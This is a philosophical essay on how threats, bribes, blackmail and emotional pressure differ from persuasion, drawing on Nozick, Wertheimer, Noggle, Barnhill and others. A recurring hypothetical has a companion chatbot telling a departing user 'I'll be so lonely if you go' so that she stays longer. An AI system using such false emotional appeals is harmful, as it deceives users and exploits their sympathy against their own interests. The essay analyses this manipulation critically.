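# Manipulation by AI systems through threats, bribes and emotional pressure, and how it differs from persuasion

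## What persuasion, coercion, bribery and emotional pressure are

An AI system, like a person, can change what someone does by giving reasons, making threats, offering money or appealing to their feelings. Philosophers and lawyers developed most of the terms for distinguishing these methods before machines could hold a conversation. Influence is the neutral term for any attempt to change what someone believes, feels or does. An AI agent is an AI system that acts through tools such as email, code or payments, as well as answering questions. A companion chatbot is one that people use, or companies sell, as a friend, partner or confidant.

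An office example shows how persuasion, coercion, bribery and emotional pressure differ. Ruth is managing the refurbishment of a building that can't open until her colleague Daniel signs a form certifying that the fire doors meet the standard. Daniel hesitates. Ruth could show him the inspector's measurements and the clause they satisfy, and answer his questions. She could threaten to have him dismissed unless he signs by Friday. She could offer him £500 to sign without looking at the measurements. Or she could remind him that she did his work for two months while he was ill, and ask how he can let her down over a signature.

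Showing Daniel the measurements is rational persuasion, which is influence through evidence or reasons that the target can weigh and reject. He may reject Ruth's case, for example, because he notices a door that nobody measured. The threat of dismissal is coercion if it gets him to sign and leaves him no reasonable alternative. Threatening to stop bringing him coffee would also be a threat, but not coercion, because he could still reasonably refuse. The £500 is a bribe, a benefit that someone offers to get another person to act against a duty or their honest judgement. If Ruth offered him £500 to come in on a Saturday and read the measurements, it would be overtime pay, because he wouldn't have to violate either one. The reminder about his illness is emotional pressure, the use of guilt, fear, pity, loneliness or affection to make refusal hard.

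The £500 gives Daniel a reason to sign, but no reason to think that the doors meet the standard, which is what everyone else will take his signature to mean.

The choice of word matters because, as Kiener points out in *Coercion*, coercion makes consent invalid and normally removes or reduces the blame for what the coerced person does. If Daniel signs for £500, he has no such excuse. Manipulation is the word people use most often when they dislike how someone influenced them, but it is harder to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) reports that writers typically distinguish it from both coercion and rational persuasion, but disagree about its exact definition and about whether everything between those two counts as manipulation.

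### Threats, offers and the baseline

Most modern work on coercion starts from an essay of 1969, also called "Coercion", by the American philosopher Robert Nozick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives a slightly simplified version of the analysis with six conditions, all of which must hold. In Ruth's case they run as follows:

- Ruth aims to keep Daniel from refusing.
- She communicates a claim to him.
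- The claim indicates that if he refuses, she will bring about a consequence that makes refusing less desirable to him than signing.
- He finds the claim credible.
- He does not refuse.
- Part of his reason for not refusing is to make that consequence less likely.

A bluff satisfies the list if Daniel believes it, but the threat must also succeed. Under Nozick's analysis, Ruth has only attempted coercion if Daniel refuses, and she hasn't coerced him if he signs because he feels sorry for her. Most theorists accept this. Kiener notes that others treat coercion as a technique the coercer uses, so someone who defies a threat and suffers for it has still been subjected to coercion.

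This list does not fully separate threats from offers. Ruth's £500 also makes refusing less attractive than signing, because Daniel now loses the chance of £500 if he refuses. Threats and offers have the same logical form. In both, one person will bring something about if, and only if, the other does a certain thing. A robber who says "Your money or your life" is making a threat, but a drug company selling a cure might offer a patient the same choice. To tell a threat from an offer, we need a baseline, which is the situation we compare the proposal with.

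A proposal has two halves: what happens if the target complies and what happens if they refuse. It is a threat if the half the target likes less would leave them worse off than the baseline, and an offer if it would not. In the dismissal case, the half Daniel likes less is refusing and losing his job. He would have kept his job without Ruth's proposal, so she is threatening him. In the money case, the half he likes less is refusing and getting nothing. He was getting nothing anyway, so she is making an offer. Ruth might also combine the two, promising £500 for a signature and dismissal for a refusal. Philosophers call this a "throffer", and it counts as a threat under the same test.

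The distinction between threats and offers is simple as long as everyone agrees on the baseline. Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events", and each of those words can mean either what usually happens or what ought to happen. In his own example, the two meanings give different answers. A slave owner beats his slave every morning, for no reason connected with anything the slave does. One day he proposes to skip the next beating if, and only if, the slave performs some task. Refusing would leave the slave no worse off than usual, so by that baseline the owner has made an offer. But the owner ought not to beat him at all, or even own him, and compared with that, refusing leaves the slave far worse off, which makes the proposal a threat.

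Nearly everyone feels that the slave faces a threat. Nozick's explanation was that when the two baselines diverge, the recipient's preference decides which one applies, and the slave prefers a life without beatings. In another of Nozick's cases, which Zimmerman (1981) discusses in *Coercive Wage Offers*, the same rule selects the other baseline. A dealer who usually sells an addict a dose for $20 now demands a disagreeable task on top of the price. The addict prefers the normal course of events, in which the dose costs $20, to the morally required one, in which the dealer supplies no drugs. Under the rule, the demand is therefore a threat, even though the dealer does not owe him a dose for $20. Critics have objected to giving the recipient's preferences this much weight. Customers would prefer free electricity, and if preference alone fixed the baseline, every warning to cut off a customer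 who does not pay would be a coercive threat.

Alan Wertheimer's 1987 book *Coercion*, now the usual starting point, bases the test on what people are owed instead of what they prefer. On this view, a proposal is a threat if it would make the recipient worse off than they ought to be, which will often mean violating their rights. The threat is coercive if the recipient also has no reasonable choice but to give in. How bad the threat must be depends on what is demanded. For example, threatening to beat someone may be enough to coerce them into signing a contract, but not into committing murder.

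Wertheimer's version handles routine mistreatment well. Suppose that Ruth's firm habitually dismisses people at the end of a project, in breach of their contracts, and Ruth tells Daniel that she will spare him if he signs. Judged by the firm's habits, she is doing him a favour, but it seems better to say that she is threatening him, because his contract already entitles him to stay. However, this version requires us to settle what people are owed before we can say whether anybody threatened them. It also has trouble with a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot". The officer proposes nothing illegitimate, yet the gunman who obeys looks coerced. Zimmerman further objected that people oppose coercion because it takes away freedom, and that if the word already contains a verdict about rights, calling something coercive adds nothing to that verdict.

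### Whether an offer can coerce the desperate

The usual view is that only threats coerce, because a threat removes an option the person had, while an offer adds one. The hard cases are offers to people who have no acceptable alternative. In an example from the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, a millionaire offers to pay for the treatment that will save a poor woman's child, on condition that she has sex with him. He did not cause her poverty or the child's illness, and his offer leaves her no worse off by either baseline. Feinberg still counted the offer as coercive, because it rearranges her options so that she must comply or suffer something unacceptable. This kind of account judges coercion by the pressure on the person choosing, so it has trouble with offers that are merely very tempting, which can produce as much pressure as a threat.

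Zimmerman thought that whether an offer to a desperate person is coercive depends on how the person became desperate. In his example, an island has two factories, where all the jobs are much worse than those on the mainland. One owner kidnaps a worker, abandons him on the island's beach and comes back the next day to offer him a job, without which he will starve. The other owner, who had no part in the kidnapping, finds him stranded and makes the same kind of proposal. Both proposals are offers, since the worker would rather have a bad job than starve, and both owners exploit him. Zimmerman held that only the kidnapper coerces him, because only the kidnapper actively prevents him from being where he would much rather be. By this test, Feinberg's millionaire exploits but does not coerce.

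Saying that an offer exploits someone rather than coerces them does little to excuse it. Zimmerman conceded that if a drowning man promises his life savings to a passer-by who won't save him for less, the promise is probably just as void as if the passer-by had pushed him in. It is also not always clear what counts as preventing. Zimmerman was inclined to say that a man who quietly corners the market in penicillin and sells it to patients at an outrageous price coerces them, but that if an accident had destroyed everyone else's stock, the same man charging the same price would only exploit them.

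The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on coercion suggests that the dispute may be more about words than substance, since the kidnapper coerces through the kidnapping, not the job offer. This seems right for the island case, but it does not settle every disagreement. Joan McGregor argued that coercion is a matter of power. On her account, it occurs when one party depends on another and has nobody else to turn to, and the stronger party can decide whether some serious evil befalls the weaker and takes advantage of that. This holds even if the dependence arose innocently, so the second factory owner may be a coercer too.

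Of these, Zimmerman's condition is the easiest to check against the facts of a case, because it depends on what the person making the offer did to close off the alternatives. If Daniel happens to be behind with his rent, Ruth's offer of £500 exploits his position, but if she held back his wages so that he would fall behind, she has coerced him. The money is a bribe in both cases, because the duty attached to his signature does not depend on how badly he needs the money.

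### The puzzle of blackmail

Suppose instead that Ruth has learnt Daniel is having an affair, and she tells him she will inform his wife unless he pays her £10,000. The law allows her to inform his wife and to ask Daniel for money, but she commits a crime if she makes one conditional on the other. In England and Wales this is blackmail under section 21 of the Theft Act 1968 and carries up to 14 years in prison, according to the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2012). Blackmail is also a crime in every American jurisdiction, as Robinson, Cahill and Bartels note in *Competing Theories of Blackmail*.

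Berman (2011), in *Blackmail*, explains why blackmail is puzzling. Ordinarily, a threat is permissible if the threatened act is permissible, and wrong if the act is wrong. A seller may refuse to hand over goods, so threatening to refuse unless the buyer pays is acceptable bargaining. Nobody may break a shopkeeper's windows, so threatening to break them unless the shopkeeper pays is extortion. Blackmail is an exception because it is a wrongful threat to do something permissible. Berman separates the legal puzzle of why the law punishes a threat to do something lawful from the moral puzzle of why it is wrong to threaten something morally permissible. Revealing to a man's friends and colleagues that he is gay, when he has chosen not to tell them, may be lawful but is plausibly wrong, so threatening to do it raises only the legal puzzle. Telling a wife that her husband is unfaithful is plausibly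 both lawful and morally permissible, so threatening to do it raises both puzzles.

Successful blackmail also looks like an ordinary sale, in which the blackmailer sells silence. Robinson and colleagues observe that the victim is arguably better off than if the blackmailer had told the secret, because the victim at least has the option to pay. The baseline of what Ruth owes Daniel is of little help, because he has no right to his wife's ignorance, and so Ruth's silence counts as an extra that she is offering to sell. Some theorists add to the test that a proposal is also illegitimate when it unduly connects a lawful act with a demand. This describes blackmail correctly but does not explain what makes the connection undue.

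Berman's own answer, the "evidentiary theory", is one of the leading ones. It holds that an act that is innocent when done for one reason can be wrong when done for another. Someone who tells Daniel's wife because she deserves to know does nothing wrong, but someone who tells her in order to hurt Daniel does. The two disclosures look identical from outside, and courts can rarely tell them apart. But a person who offers to keep quiet for £10,000 has shown that concern for the wife is not the motive. On this view, the threat is evidence that carrying it out would be wrong, which makes blackmail a kind of extortion, a threat to do something wrongful.

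This emphasis on motive can be challenged. Westen (2012), in *Why the Paradox of Blackmail Is So Hard to Resolve*, argues that in the truly paradoxical cases the crime rests on the intuition that people are culpable if their purpose is to inflict harm, even when they reasonably believe that harm is the lesser evil. Westen thinks this misapplies ideas about purpose and motive that are valid elsewhere. If it is better on the whole for Daniel's wife to know, it is not obvious why an informant's spite should make a permissible disclosure wrong, since she would learn the same thing from a kind informant.

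### Why the presence of emotion settles nothing

Emotional blackmail, such as making it clear that one will sulk or withdraw one's friendship unless one gets one's way, has the form of a threat when the existing friendship is the baseline. It seldom leaves the other person without a reasonable alternative, and philosophers of coercion generally put it outside their subject. The philosopher Stephen White argues that it nonetheless shares a fault with ordinary blackmail, because both make the target responsible for whether the threatener carries out the threat. If Ruth told Daniel that she would harm herself unless he signed, she would place a burden on him that he should not have to bear, even if harming herself would not wrong him.

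Ruth's reminder about Daniel's illness has no "unless" in it and works through guilt alone, but using guilt is not always manipulative. Suppose the form on Daniel's desk is a report that the fire doors are faulty, and he has left it unsigned for a week because the paperwork bores him. Ruth says, "People are sleeping in that building. How will you feel if there is a fire tonight?" She is again using guilt, with some fear added, and again making it hard to refuse, but few would call this manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation likewise allows that inducing guilt about an act may not be manipulative if the act is seriously immoral. Influence can also be unemotional without being rational, for example if Ruth read out the measurements of the nine doors that passed in a flat voice and left out the tenth, which failed.

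Whether an influence is open or hidden does not determine whether it is manipulation either. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, notes that nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips often work on people who know what is happening to them. One of his examples is a television advertisement from the 1964 American election, which showed a small child counting flowers just before a nuclear explosion and insinuated that Barry Goldwater was likely to start a war. Critics often cite it as manipulation, but Noggle finds it hard to see anything deceptive in its appeal to fear.

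Ordinary judgement is no steadier. *Social Influence across conversational contexts* (Muir, Dewdney and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a friend who gets someone to come to the pub when they cannot afford it, by implying that only a bad friend would refuse. This could be called persuasion, manipulation or coercion. In the study, 164 people in the United Kingdom rated 42 techniques of influence. They saw the persuasive techniques as covert and fairly harmless, and the manipulative and coercive ones, which clustered together, as overt and harmful. The researchers had expected the manipulative and coercive techniques to seem the most covert. Individuals also differed a good deal. The study measured opinions of the techniques, not their effects, but it suggests that asking people whether an appeal feels manipulative is not a reliable way to identify manipulation. Ruth's two appeals both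 use guilt on the same man, and equally openly, so distinguishing them requires examining how the guilt bears on his decision.

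## Where philosophers draw the line between persuasion and manipulation

Ruth's work for Daniel while he was ill has no bearing on whether the fire doors meet the standard, but the people asleep in the building are the reason to sign a report about faulty doors. Most philosophers who write about manipulation would look for the difference between her two appeals in something like this contrast. They disagree about how to describe it, and about whether the same description fits flattery, nagging, sulking and other behavior people call manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation sorts most of their definitions into three rough groups, which treat manipulation as bypassing the target's reason, as trickery, or as pressure. Other writers combine these or doubt that any definition will work.

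One short message can test them all. Helen has been talking to a companion chatbot for an hour and types that she is going to bed. The chatbot replies, "I'll be so lonely if you go", and she stays for another half hour. Suppose employees of the chatbot's company wrote the line, so that we can avoid the question of whether software can intend anything. They don't believe the chatbot can feel lonely, and they use the line because people who see it stay longer.

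### Getting round the target's reason

If manipulation had to bypass reason, subliminal advertising would count, at least as people usually imagine it, but almost nothing else would. In the imagined version, the words "Drink Coke" flash up too briefly for anyone to notice, and people in the audience buy a Coke without having thought about it. Subliminal advertising probably doesn't work like this, but if it did, it would be a clear case of manipulation. Guilt trips, flattery and exaggeration all give people something to think about, even if they then think badly. Helen reads the message, understands it and decides to stay, so it hasn't literally bypassed her reason.

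A weaker version requires only that the influence escape notice. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. It counts influence as covert if the target is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it.

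This works well for framing effects, where the wording of a fact changes what people do about it. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, describes a doctor who thinks an expensive treatment would be wasted on a 90-year-old patient with at most six months to live. The patient wants every available treatment. The doctor could truthfully tell her that 90% of people who have this one survive. Instead he tells her, also truthfully, that 10% do not survive, and she refuses it as too risky, unaware that the wording changed her decision.

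People sometimes defend framing by saying that the doctor has to put the figure one way or the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry responds with an analogy. Passengers in a crowded subway car can't help bumping into one another, but that doesn't entitle a man on his way to a job interview to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes.

Nagging and guilt trips are a harder problem for the view that manipulation must be covert, because they are obvious. In *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, Barnhill describes Janice, who has booked a trip to Brazil, and her father, Mike, who would rather she saved the money. All weekend he tells her that the country is dangerous and that he and her mother will be sick with fear, until she feels so guilty that she cancels. Janice may know exactly what he is doing and still feel guilty. Barnhill concludes that manipulation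 doesn't have to be secret, though manipulators like secrecy because it makes success more likely.

Some defenders of the covert view say that the manipulator's intention must be hidden, rather than the influence itself. This fits Iago, who can manipulate Othello because Othello takes him for a friend, but not a teenager who openly asks for a new phone forty times in a week. Another defence is to deny that open guilt trips are manipulation. On this account, if Janice knows that Mike is trying to make her feel guilty, she can weigh that fact along with everything else. If she could have resisted and didn't, she acted on a bad reason of her own, and if she couldn't resist, he coerced her. This position is consistent, but it excludes some of the clearest examples of manipulation. It also assumes that people who know where a feeling came from can discount it accordingly, which people often fail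 to do when someone guilt-trips them.

Whether the influence on Helen is hidden depends on which part of it we look at. She can see that the message asks her to stay and appeals to her pity, but not that the staff picked the sentence because it keeps people talking longer. If the company printed that reason under the message, none of the influence would be hidden, so by this test it would no longer be manipulation, though some users would probably stay anyway.

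A broader definition counts any non-rational influence on a decision as manipulation, whether or not it is hidden. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation "perverts" the way a person reaches decisions. This definition covers open guilt trips, but it also covers too much else. Graphic pictures of what smoking does may tell a smoker nothing new, and a smart suit is poor evidence of what a job applicant is like on other days, yet neither seems manipulative. One could count some emotions as rational responses, but then we would need to know which ones, and that is close to what we wanted the definition to tell us.

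### Good reasons in the hands of a manipulator

Gorin challenges an assumption behind all of these versions, that someone who gives another person good reasons cannot be manipulating them. In one of his cases, a man plans to tell you an enormous lie in two months' time. To get you to believe it, he spends the two months giving you sensible advice and sound arguments, telling you truths that are easy to check and criticising other people for lying. Then he has to leave the country before he can tell the lie. Everything he told you was sound, but if you read about the plan in his journal a year later, you could reasonably conclude that he had been manipulating you the whole time.

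Gorin's other case is a presidential candidate who cares only about global warming. She knows that most voters oppose what she would do about it, so she asks polling experts which other policies are popular, adopts those and argues for them persuasively. If the popular policies are also the right ones, the people who vote for her because of them have good reasons for their vote and act on those reasons, but she still seems to have manipulated them.

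A manipulator can use a sound argument, even though the targets in both cases are wrong about why they are hearing these arguments. In 1995 the philosopher Claudia Mills defined manipulation as offering people bad reasons disguised as good ones, and added that manipulators judge a reason by its effect, not its quality. Gorin points out that these two remarks conflict, because someone who cares only about effect will use a good reason whenever it works better.

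Later definitions in this family therefore concern the link between the influence and the target's reasons. In 2018 Gorin described manipulation as influence that deliberately "fails to track reasons". In Michael Klenk's related account, the failure is careless rather than deliberate. On either view, if the chatbot had reminded Helen that she wanted to finish a letter to her sister that night, it would make little difference to whether the message was manipulative. The reminder might be true and useful, but its usefulness would be a coincidence if the company's system sends whichever sentence keeps each user in the conversation longest.

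In Massimo Renzo's 2025 version, a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that those efforts fall short. The person may do something they have no good reason to do, or do the right thing for the wrong reason. The second possibility fits the case of Ruth and Daniel. If the fire doors do meet the standard, Daniel ought to sign because of the measurements, but Ruth gets him to sign because he owes her a favour.

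The standard objection to these accounts is that people have several kinds of reason. If Helen believes the chatbot is lonely, that belief gives her a reason to stay, out of kindness, although the facts give her none. Prudential and moral reasons can also conflict, as when a son turns down a promotion in another city because his father can't manage alone. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes, it is hard to judge whether the definition is right until we know which reasons a manipulator interferes with.

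### Trickery

Iago, who leads Othello into jealousy and murder largely by insinuation, is the model for the second family. *Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) makes this idea of leading someone astray more exact. It describes belief, desire and emotion as three psychological "levers", each with ideal settings. Acting manipulatively means trying to move one of a person's levers further from its ideal.

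Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the ones that are relevant to the situation. Lying violates the first ideal, and introducing red herrings violates the second. Desires should match what the person believes there is most reason to do, so tempting someone who is fasting is manipulative. Emotions should fit the facts, and because they direct attention, they should make things stand out in proportion to their importance.

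Noggle uses that last ideal to explain sulking. Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing where to eat. Hansel chose last time, and tonight Gretel wants Lebanese food, but he wants Chinese, so he sulks. She already knows what he wants, so his sulking gives her no new information. He is playing on her sympathy to make her give his preference more weight than it deserves on her night to choose. The chatbot's message to Helen works much like Hansel's sulking, but it also includes a falsehood. Even if the chatbot were lonely, that might not be important enough to outweigh her sleep, and the message draws her attention to it just as she is leaving.

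Mills's definition doesn't cover sulking, because a person who sulks offers no reasons, good or bad. Barnhill compares two cases where the influence is a smell. A man bakes cookies before showing his house because the smell will make buyers more inclined to make an offer. A bakery puts fresh cookies in an open window to draw in people walking past. Barnhill thinks only the house seller is manipulating anyone, because a delicious smell is an acceptable reason to want a cookie but a poor reason to want a house.

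### When an emotional appeal is legitimate

Noggle's account implies that no method of influence is manipulative in itself. Describing starving children in vivid detail, so that a listener feels as much sorrow as the children's suffering warrants, is a non-rational method, but Noggle regards it as moral persuasion. It would be manipulative if the speaker were trying to move the listener away from the appropriate feeling.

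Barnhill makes the same point with a second story about Janice and Mike. This time Janice has embezzled money from her employer. Mike spends the weekend telling her that this was wrong and that she should give the money back, and she feels very guilty and returns it. The repetition and the guilt are the same as in the Brazil case, but few people would call this manipulation. Here Mike thinks the guilt is deserved. In the Brazil case, his real objection was the expense, and Barnhill stipulates that he thought the guilt he was causing was excessive.

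An appeal can also arouse the wrong kind of emotion. In one of Noggle's examples, Mary has to cancel a picnic with Peter and Paul. Paul, who dislikes her, tries to make Peter angry about it, though the cancellation warrants only some disappointment. Or the emotion may be reasonable but irrelevant to the decision. Jill is afraid of losing her job, perhaps with good reason. While she and Jack are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays, he mentions lay-offs so that she will be too anxious to stand up to him.

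These cases suggest, as a working rule, that an emotional appeal is legitimate when the facts warrant both the emotion and its strength, and when the emotion bears on the decision. Ruth could fairly mention what she did during Daniel's illness if she were asking him to cover for her while she was away, but her help then is not a reason to certify a fire door.

Even an emotional appeal like "I'll be so lonely if you go" can be persuasion rather than manipulation. A widower might say it to his daughter when she asks how he would feel if she took a job abroad. If it is true, he is telling her something she wants to know and that matters to her decision. If he would actually be content, the appeal is manipulative because the facts don't warrant her pity. It is also manipulative if he says it whenever she gets up to leave after Sunday lunch, because even if it is true every time, he is making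 a small thing seem more important than it is.

### Whose standard decides

In the Brazil case, the guilt was excessive by Mike's own standard. Noggle considered two other standards, an objective one and the target's own, but chose the influencer's for two reasons. First, it makes manipulation similar to lying, since a person who says something they believe to be false is lying even if it turns out to be true. Second, a rule against manipulation is of little use to people who cannot tell when they are breaking it, and people can always consult their own view of what someone else ought to believe or feel.

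Noggle's view has some odd results, which he accepts. A child who sulks because he really thinks his troubles matter more than everyone else's is selfish but not manipulative. A sincere racist who stirs up racial fear isn't manipulating his listeners either, though he may be doing something worse. Gillian Brock objected with the case of an advertiser who sincerely believes in his own non-rational appeal. Noggle answered that such advertisers, if there are any, do not manipulate, just as someone who sincerely preaches that the earth is flat does not lie.

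Others, including Jason Hanna, hold that the belief or feeling must actually be faulty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Barnhill suspects that ordinary usage is inconsistent on this point. If the employee who wrote the line was convinced that the chatbot suffers whenever a user leaves, then by Noggle's standard the employee did not manipulate Helen. By an objective standard, the employee did manipulate her if the chatbot feels nothing, because her pity is still misplaced.

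Noggle concedes that the influencer's standard is hard for outsiders to apply. To tell whether Smith manipulated Jones into a rage, we would need to know how angry Smith thinks Jones ought to be, how angry Smith thinks Jones already is, and what effect Smith expects to have. We may know this about a friend, but when a message comes from a company, or no person wrote it, outsiders usually have only the words and the facts they refer to. The objective standard seems more useful for judging such messages, although we cannot use it to tell a deceiver from someone who is honestly mistaken.

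Gorin thinks that both Noggle and Mills overlook people who manipulate others into doing what they should do. Barnhill gives the example of a nurse who gets a stubborn patient to take his heart medicine by asking flirtatiously whether he is going to make her beg. Noggle's account probably covers this case, because its ideals apply to the feelings and desires behind an action as well as to the action itself. A man who takes a heart pill to please a nurse does the right thing from an odd motive.

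Barnhill objects that Noggle's definition is too broad. An adviser tells a president that decisions which look tough will get him re-elected, and the president makes them for that reason. The adviser has knowingly encouraged excessive selfishness, but it seems more natural to call this bad advice than manipulation. Barnhill therefore adds the condition that the target must fall short of the ideals in a way that typically goes against their self-interest, or is likely to in the circumstances. The nurse still manipulates the patient, because responding to flirtation isn't typically a way of looking after oneself, even if it was this time. Barnhill also excludes lying and intimidation from the definition, and admits that these exceptions may look ad hoc.

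### Pressure short of coercion

Charm, nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail don't fit easily into accounts that define manipulation as trickery, because they can work on people whose beliefs are accurate and whose feelings are in proportion. If Helen's chatbot had replied, "If you go now, I won't talk to you tomorrow", that might have been true, and she might have been right to be upset by it.

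*A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, contains one of the earliest sustained treatments of manipulation, including cases of pressure that fall between convincing someone and coercing them. In a case quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a physician wants a patient to take a drug that the patient medically needs, and makes it clear that a refusal will be upsetting. The patient is intimidated. He isn't convinced that the drug is the best course, but he agrees to take it because that seems likely to improve his relationship with the physician. Refusing would be "awkward and difficult", but not overwhelmingly hard.

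Faden, Beauchamp and King place manipulation on a scale between rational persuasion, which involves no pressure, and coercion. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver draw the line between manipulation and coercion at incentives so strong that nobody could reasonably expect a rational person to resist them. This is close to the idea that coercion leaves someone no reasonable alternative.

But the middle of the scale also includes cases that aren't manipulation. A library that fines people for late books puts mild pressure on them, and hardly anyone would call that manipulative. Barnhill describes two strangers at a clearance sale who grab the same coat at the same time. One of them glares and says, "Let it go, or you'll be sorry!" The other doesn't expect violence but is intimidated and lets go. Barnhill thinks the first stranger has overpowered the second one's will, whereas a manipulator would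 have changed it. The scale also leaves out the doctor who chose his wording so carefully, because he put no pressure on his patient. Most writers who discuss pressure avoid this last problem by claiming only that pressure is one form of manipulation.

The physician's case does show that it matters where the bad consequences of refusing come from, which the trickery accounts miss. If the widower's daughter goes abroad, he will be lonely whether he mentions it or not, so he is reporting a consequence. The physician adds one, by making the patient's future treatment less pleasant if he refuses. "I won't talk to you tomorrow" also adds a consequence, and compared with how Helen's evenings normally go, it is a threat. "I'll be so lonely" is harder to classify. It is phrased as a report, but there is no loneliness to report, and Helen feels guilty as she reaches for the off switch only because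 the company wanted her to.

### Attempts to join the accounts or replace them

The simplest way to define manipulation so that it covers both trickery and pressure is to count either one. Joel Rudinow did roughly this in 1978, in one of the first philosophical papers on manipulation. In his final definition, people attempt to manipulate someone when they try to influence that person's behaviour by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. Pressure counts only if the manipulator aims it at a weakness that will leave the target unable to resist.

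In an example from Rudinow, which Barnhill retells, a man called Jones is leaving for his weekly poker game. He has not spent an evening at home for two weeks. His wife appears in a see-through nightdress and tries to seduce him. He accuses her of trying to manipulate him into staying at home, adding that she isn't even interested in sex, and she cheerfully admits it. She is using what both of them regard as his weak spot, without deceiving or threatening him.

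Helen's weak spot may simply be her kindness, and it seems harsh to call that a weakness. Barnhill uses the term "contextual weakness" for a trait that normally serves someone well but is a liability in a particular situation, and a manipulator can create that situation. Helen's concern for others does her no harm among people who have feelings, but it becomes a liability when she is talking to an AI system that can effortlessly produce endless sad sentences.

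Rudinow's definition covers more cases than either half of it would alone. However, it doesn't explain why we use a single word for both tricking people and pressuring them. Patricia Greenspan has suggested that manipulation is a hybrid of coercion and deception, but peer pressure can occur without false beliefs, and misdirection without pressure.

In the 2025 book *Manipulation*, Noggle proposes that the common element is a mistake. On this "Mistake Account", manipulation is influence that works by introducing a mistake into the target's mental states or processes. With trickery, the mistake is a false belief, an unfitting emotion or something similar. With pressure, it is akrasia, or weakness of will, in which people act against their own judgement of what would be best. The parent of the teenager who wants a phone may buy it while still thinking that doing so is wrong.

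The view that manipulation works by getting someone to make a mistake handles two versions of Helen's case well. In one, she falsely believes that the chatbot will be lonely. In the other, she knows it won't be and thinks she should go to bed, but can't bring herself to close the window. Her mistake there is akrasia, or acting against her own judgment. In a third version, she knows what she is talking to, likes hearing that something will miss her and judges the half hour well spent. She makes no mistake, so on this view the company has tried to manipulate her and failed.

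Pressure may not always work through weakness of will, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry leaves the question open. The parent might sensibly decide that a quiet house is worth the price of a phone. The physician's patient might be right that good relations with his doctor matter more than his reservations about one drug. If so, neither acts against his own judgement, because the pressure has changed what is best for him to do. If these are still cases of manipulation, the Mistake Account fails to cover them, and if they are not, the example that first made the pressure view attractive may not be manipulation either.

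Cohen (2025) gives up the search for conditions that every case must meet. Felicia Ackerman had already suggested in 1995 that manipulation is connected with a long list of features, such as deceptiveness, shrewdness, pressure and playing on non-rational impulses, none of which is either necessary or enough. Cohen's account has more structure. To see an influence as manipulation is to see it through a metaphor, that of operating a person like a machine. How well the metaphor fits depends on several features:

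- whether the influencer intends to work on the target in this way
- whether the influence gets "into the target's head"
- whether it exploits psychological vulnerabilities
- how hard it is to see through
- whether it has effects that the target doesn't want
- how far it departs from what people expect in that situation.

Most of these come in degrees, so there is no sharp boundary between clear manipulation and clear innocence. Helen's message scores high on the first three. It is partly transparent, and whether its effects are unwanted depends on how she feels about the lost sleep. Expectations are harder to judge because companion chatbots are too new for people to have settled expectations of them.

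A concept with fuzzy edges can still be useful. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, borrow a comparison with mountains, which geologists study and climbers climb although nobody can say exactly where a hill becomes one. They also warn that the usual philosophical method, testing definitions against intuitions about cases, may rely on intuitions peculiar to philosophers from rich, educated Western societies. But under a cluster definition, two people can agree on every fact about Helen's message, weigh the features differently and have no way to settle who is right. Cohen's cluster is also so wide that it includes calming someone's insecurities by non-rational means to make a conversation go more smoothly, which many people would call tact.

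The debate between the two newest theories continues. In *Journal of Practical Ethics new content alert*, De Marco and Davies announced an exchange in which Noggle and Cohen each present their own account and respond to the other's. The first issue is scheduled for September 2026, and comments from four more authors are due in March 2027.

### Four questions to ask of a message

Much practical work can go ahead without settling which account is right. Barnhill argued in 2022 that, in applied ethics, agreeing on a definition often matters less than identifying the feature that prompted the charge of manipulation and asking whether influence with that feature is a problem. Cass Sunstein similarly thinks that an approximate definition is enough for law. The accounts above suggest four such features, which we can put as questions.

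- Is it true? This covers false claims, and also misleading impressions and emotions that the facts don't warrant.
- Is it relevant? The fact or feeling should bear on the decision at hand, and about as heavily as the speaker makes out.
- Is it open? The target should be able to see that someone is trying to influence them, by what means and for what purpose.
- Can the target refuse at no imposed cost? Costs that would follow anyway don't count, but costs that the speaker adds do.

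An attempt to influence someone can fail on any one of these questions and pass on the others. Ruth's £500 fails only on relevance. The doctor's 10% is true and relevant, and his patient is free to refuse his advice, but she can't see how the wording affects her. The man who gives two months of good advice in preparation for a lie also fails only on openness, which is why the question about openness has to cover purpose. A teenager may make a true, relevant and completely open case for a new phone but fail on freedom to refuse, by making the evening miserable for anyone who says no.

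A bad answer to one of these questions doesn't prove manipulation. Someone who repeats a false rumour in good faith says something untrue, and the library charges people money when it collects fines, but neither is manipulating anyone. The questions help people identify what they object to, so that those who disagree about the word "manipulation" can argue about the same thing. People also have to ask them about the whole situation, not just the sentence, because the widower and the chatbot use exactly the same words.

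The message to Helen is false, given what the staff believe about their chatbot. If it were true, it would be relevant, but hardly a good enough reason to stay up. She can see the request but not the reason for it. Refusing makes her feel only slightly guilty, but the company created that guilt. A reply such as "Good night. We can carry on tomorrow if you like" would do better on all four questions, and presumably fewer people would stay up because of it.

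## What makes manipulation wrong, and whether it needs an intention

Helen's half hour of lost sleep is a small harm. If the chatbot's message had kept her from driving home drunk, most people would forgive the company for sending it, and some would say the company had done nothing wrong. Philosophers who write about manipulation disagree about which reaction is right.

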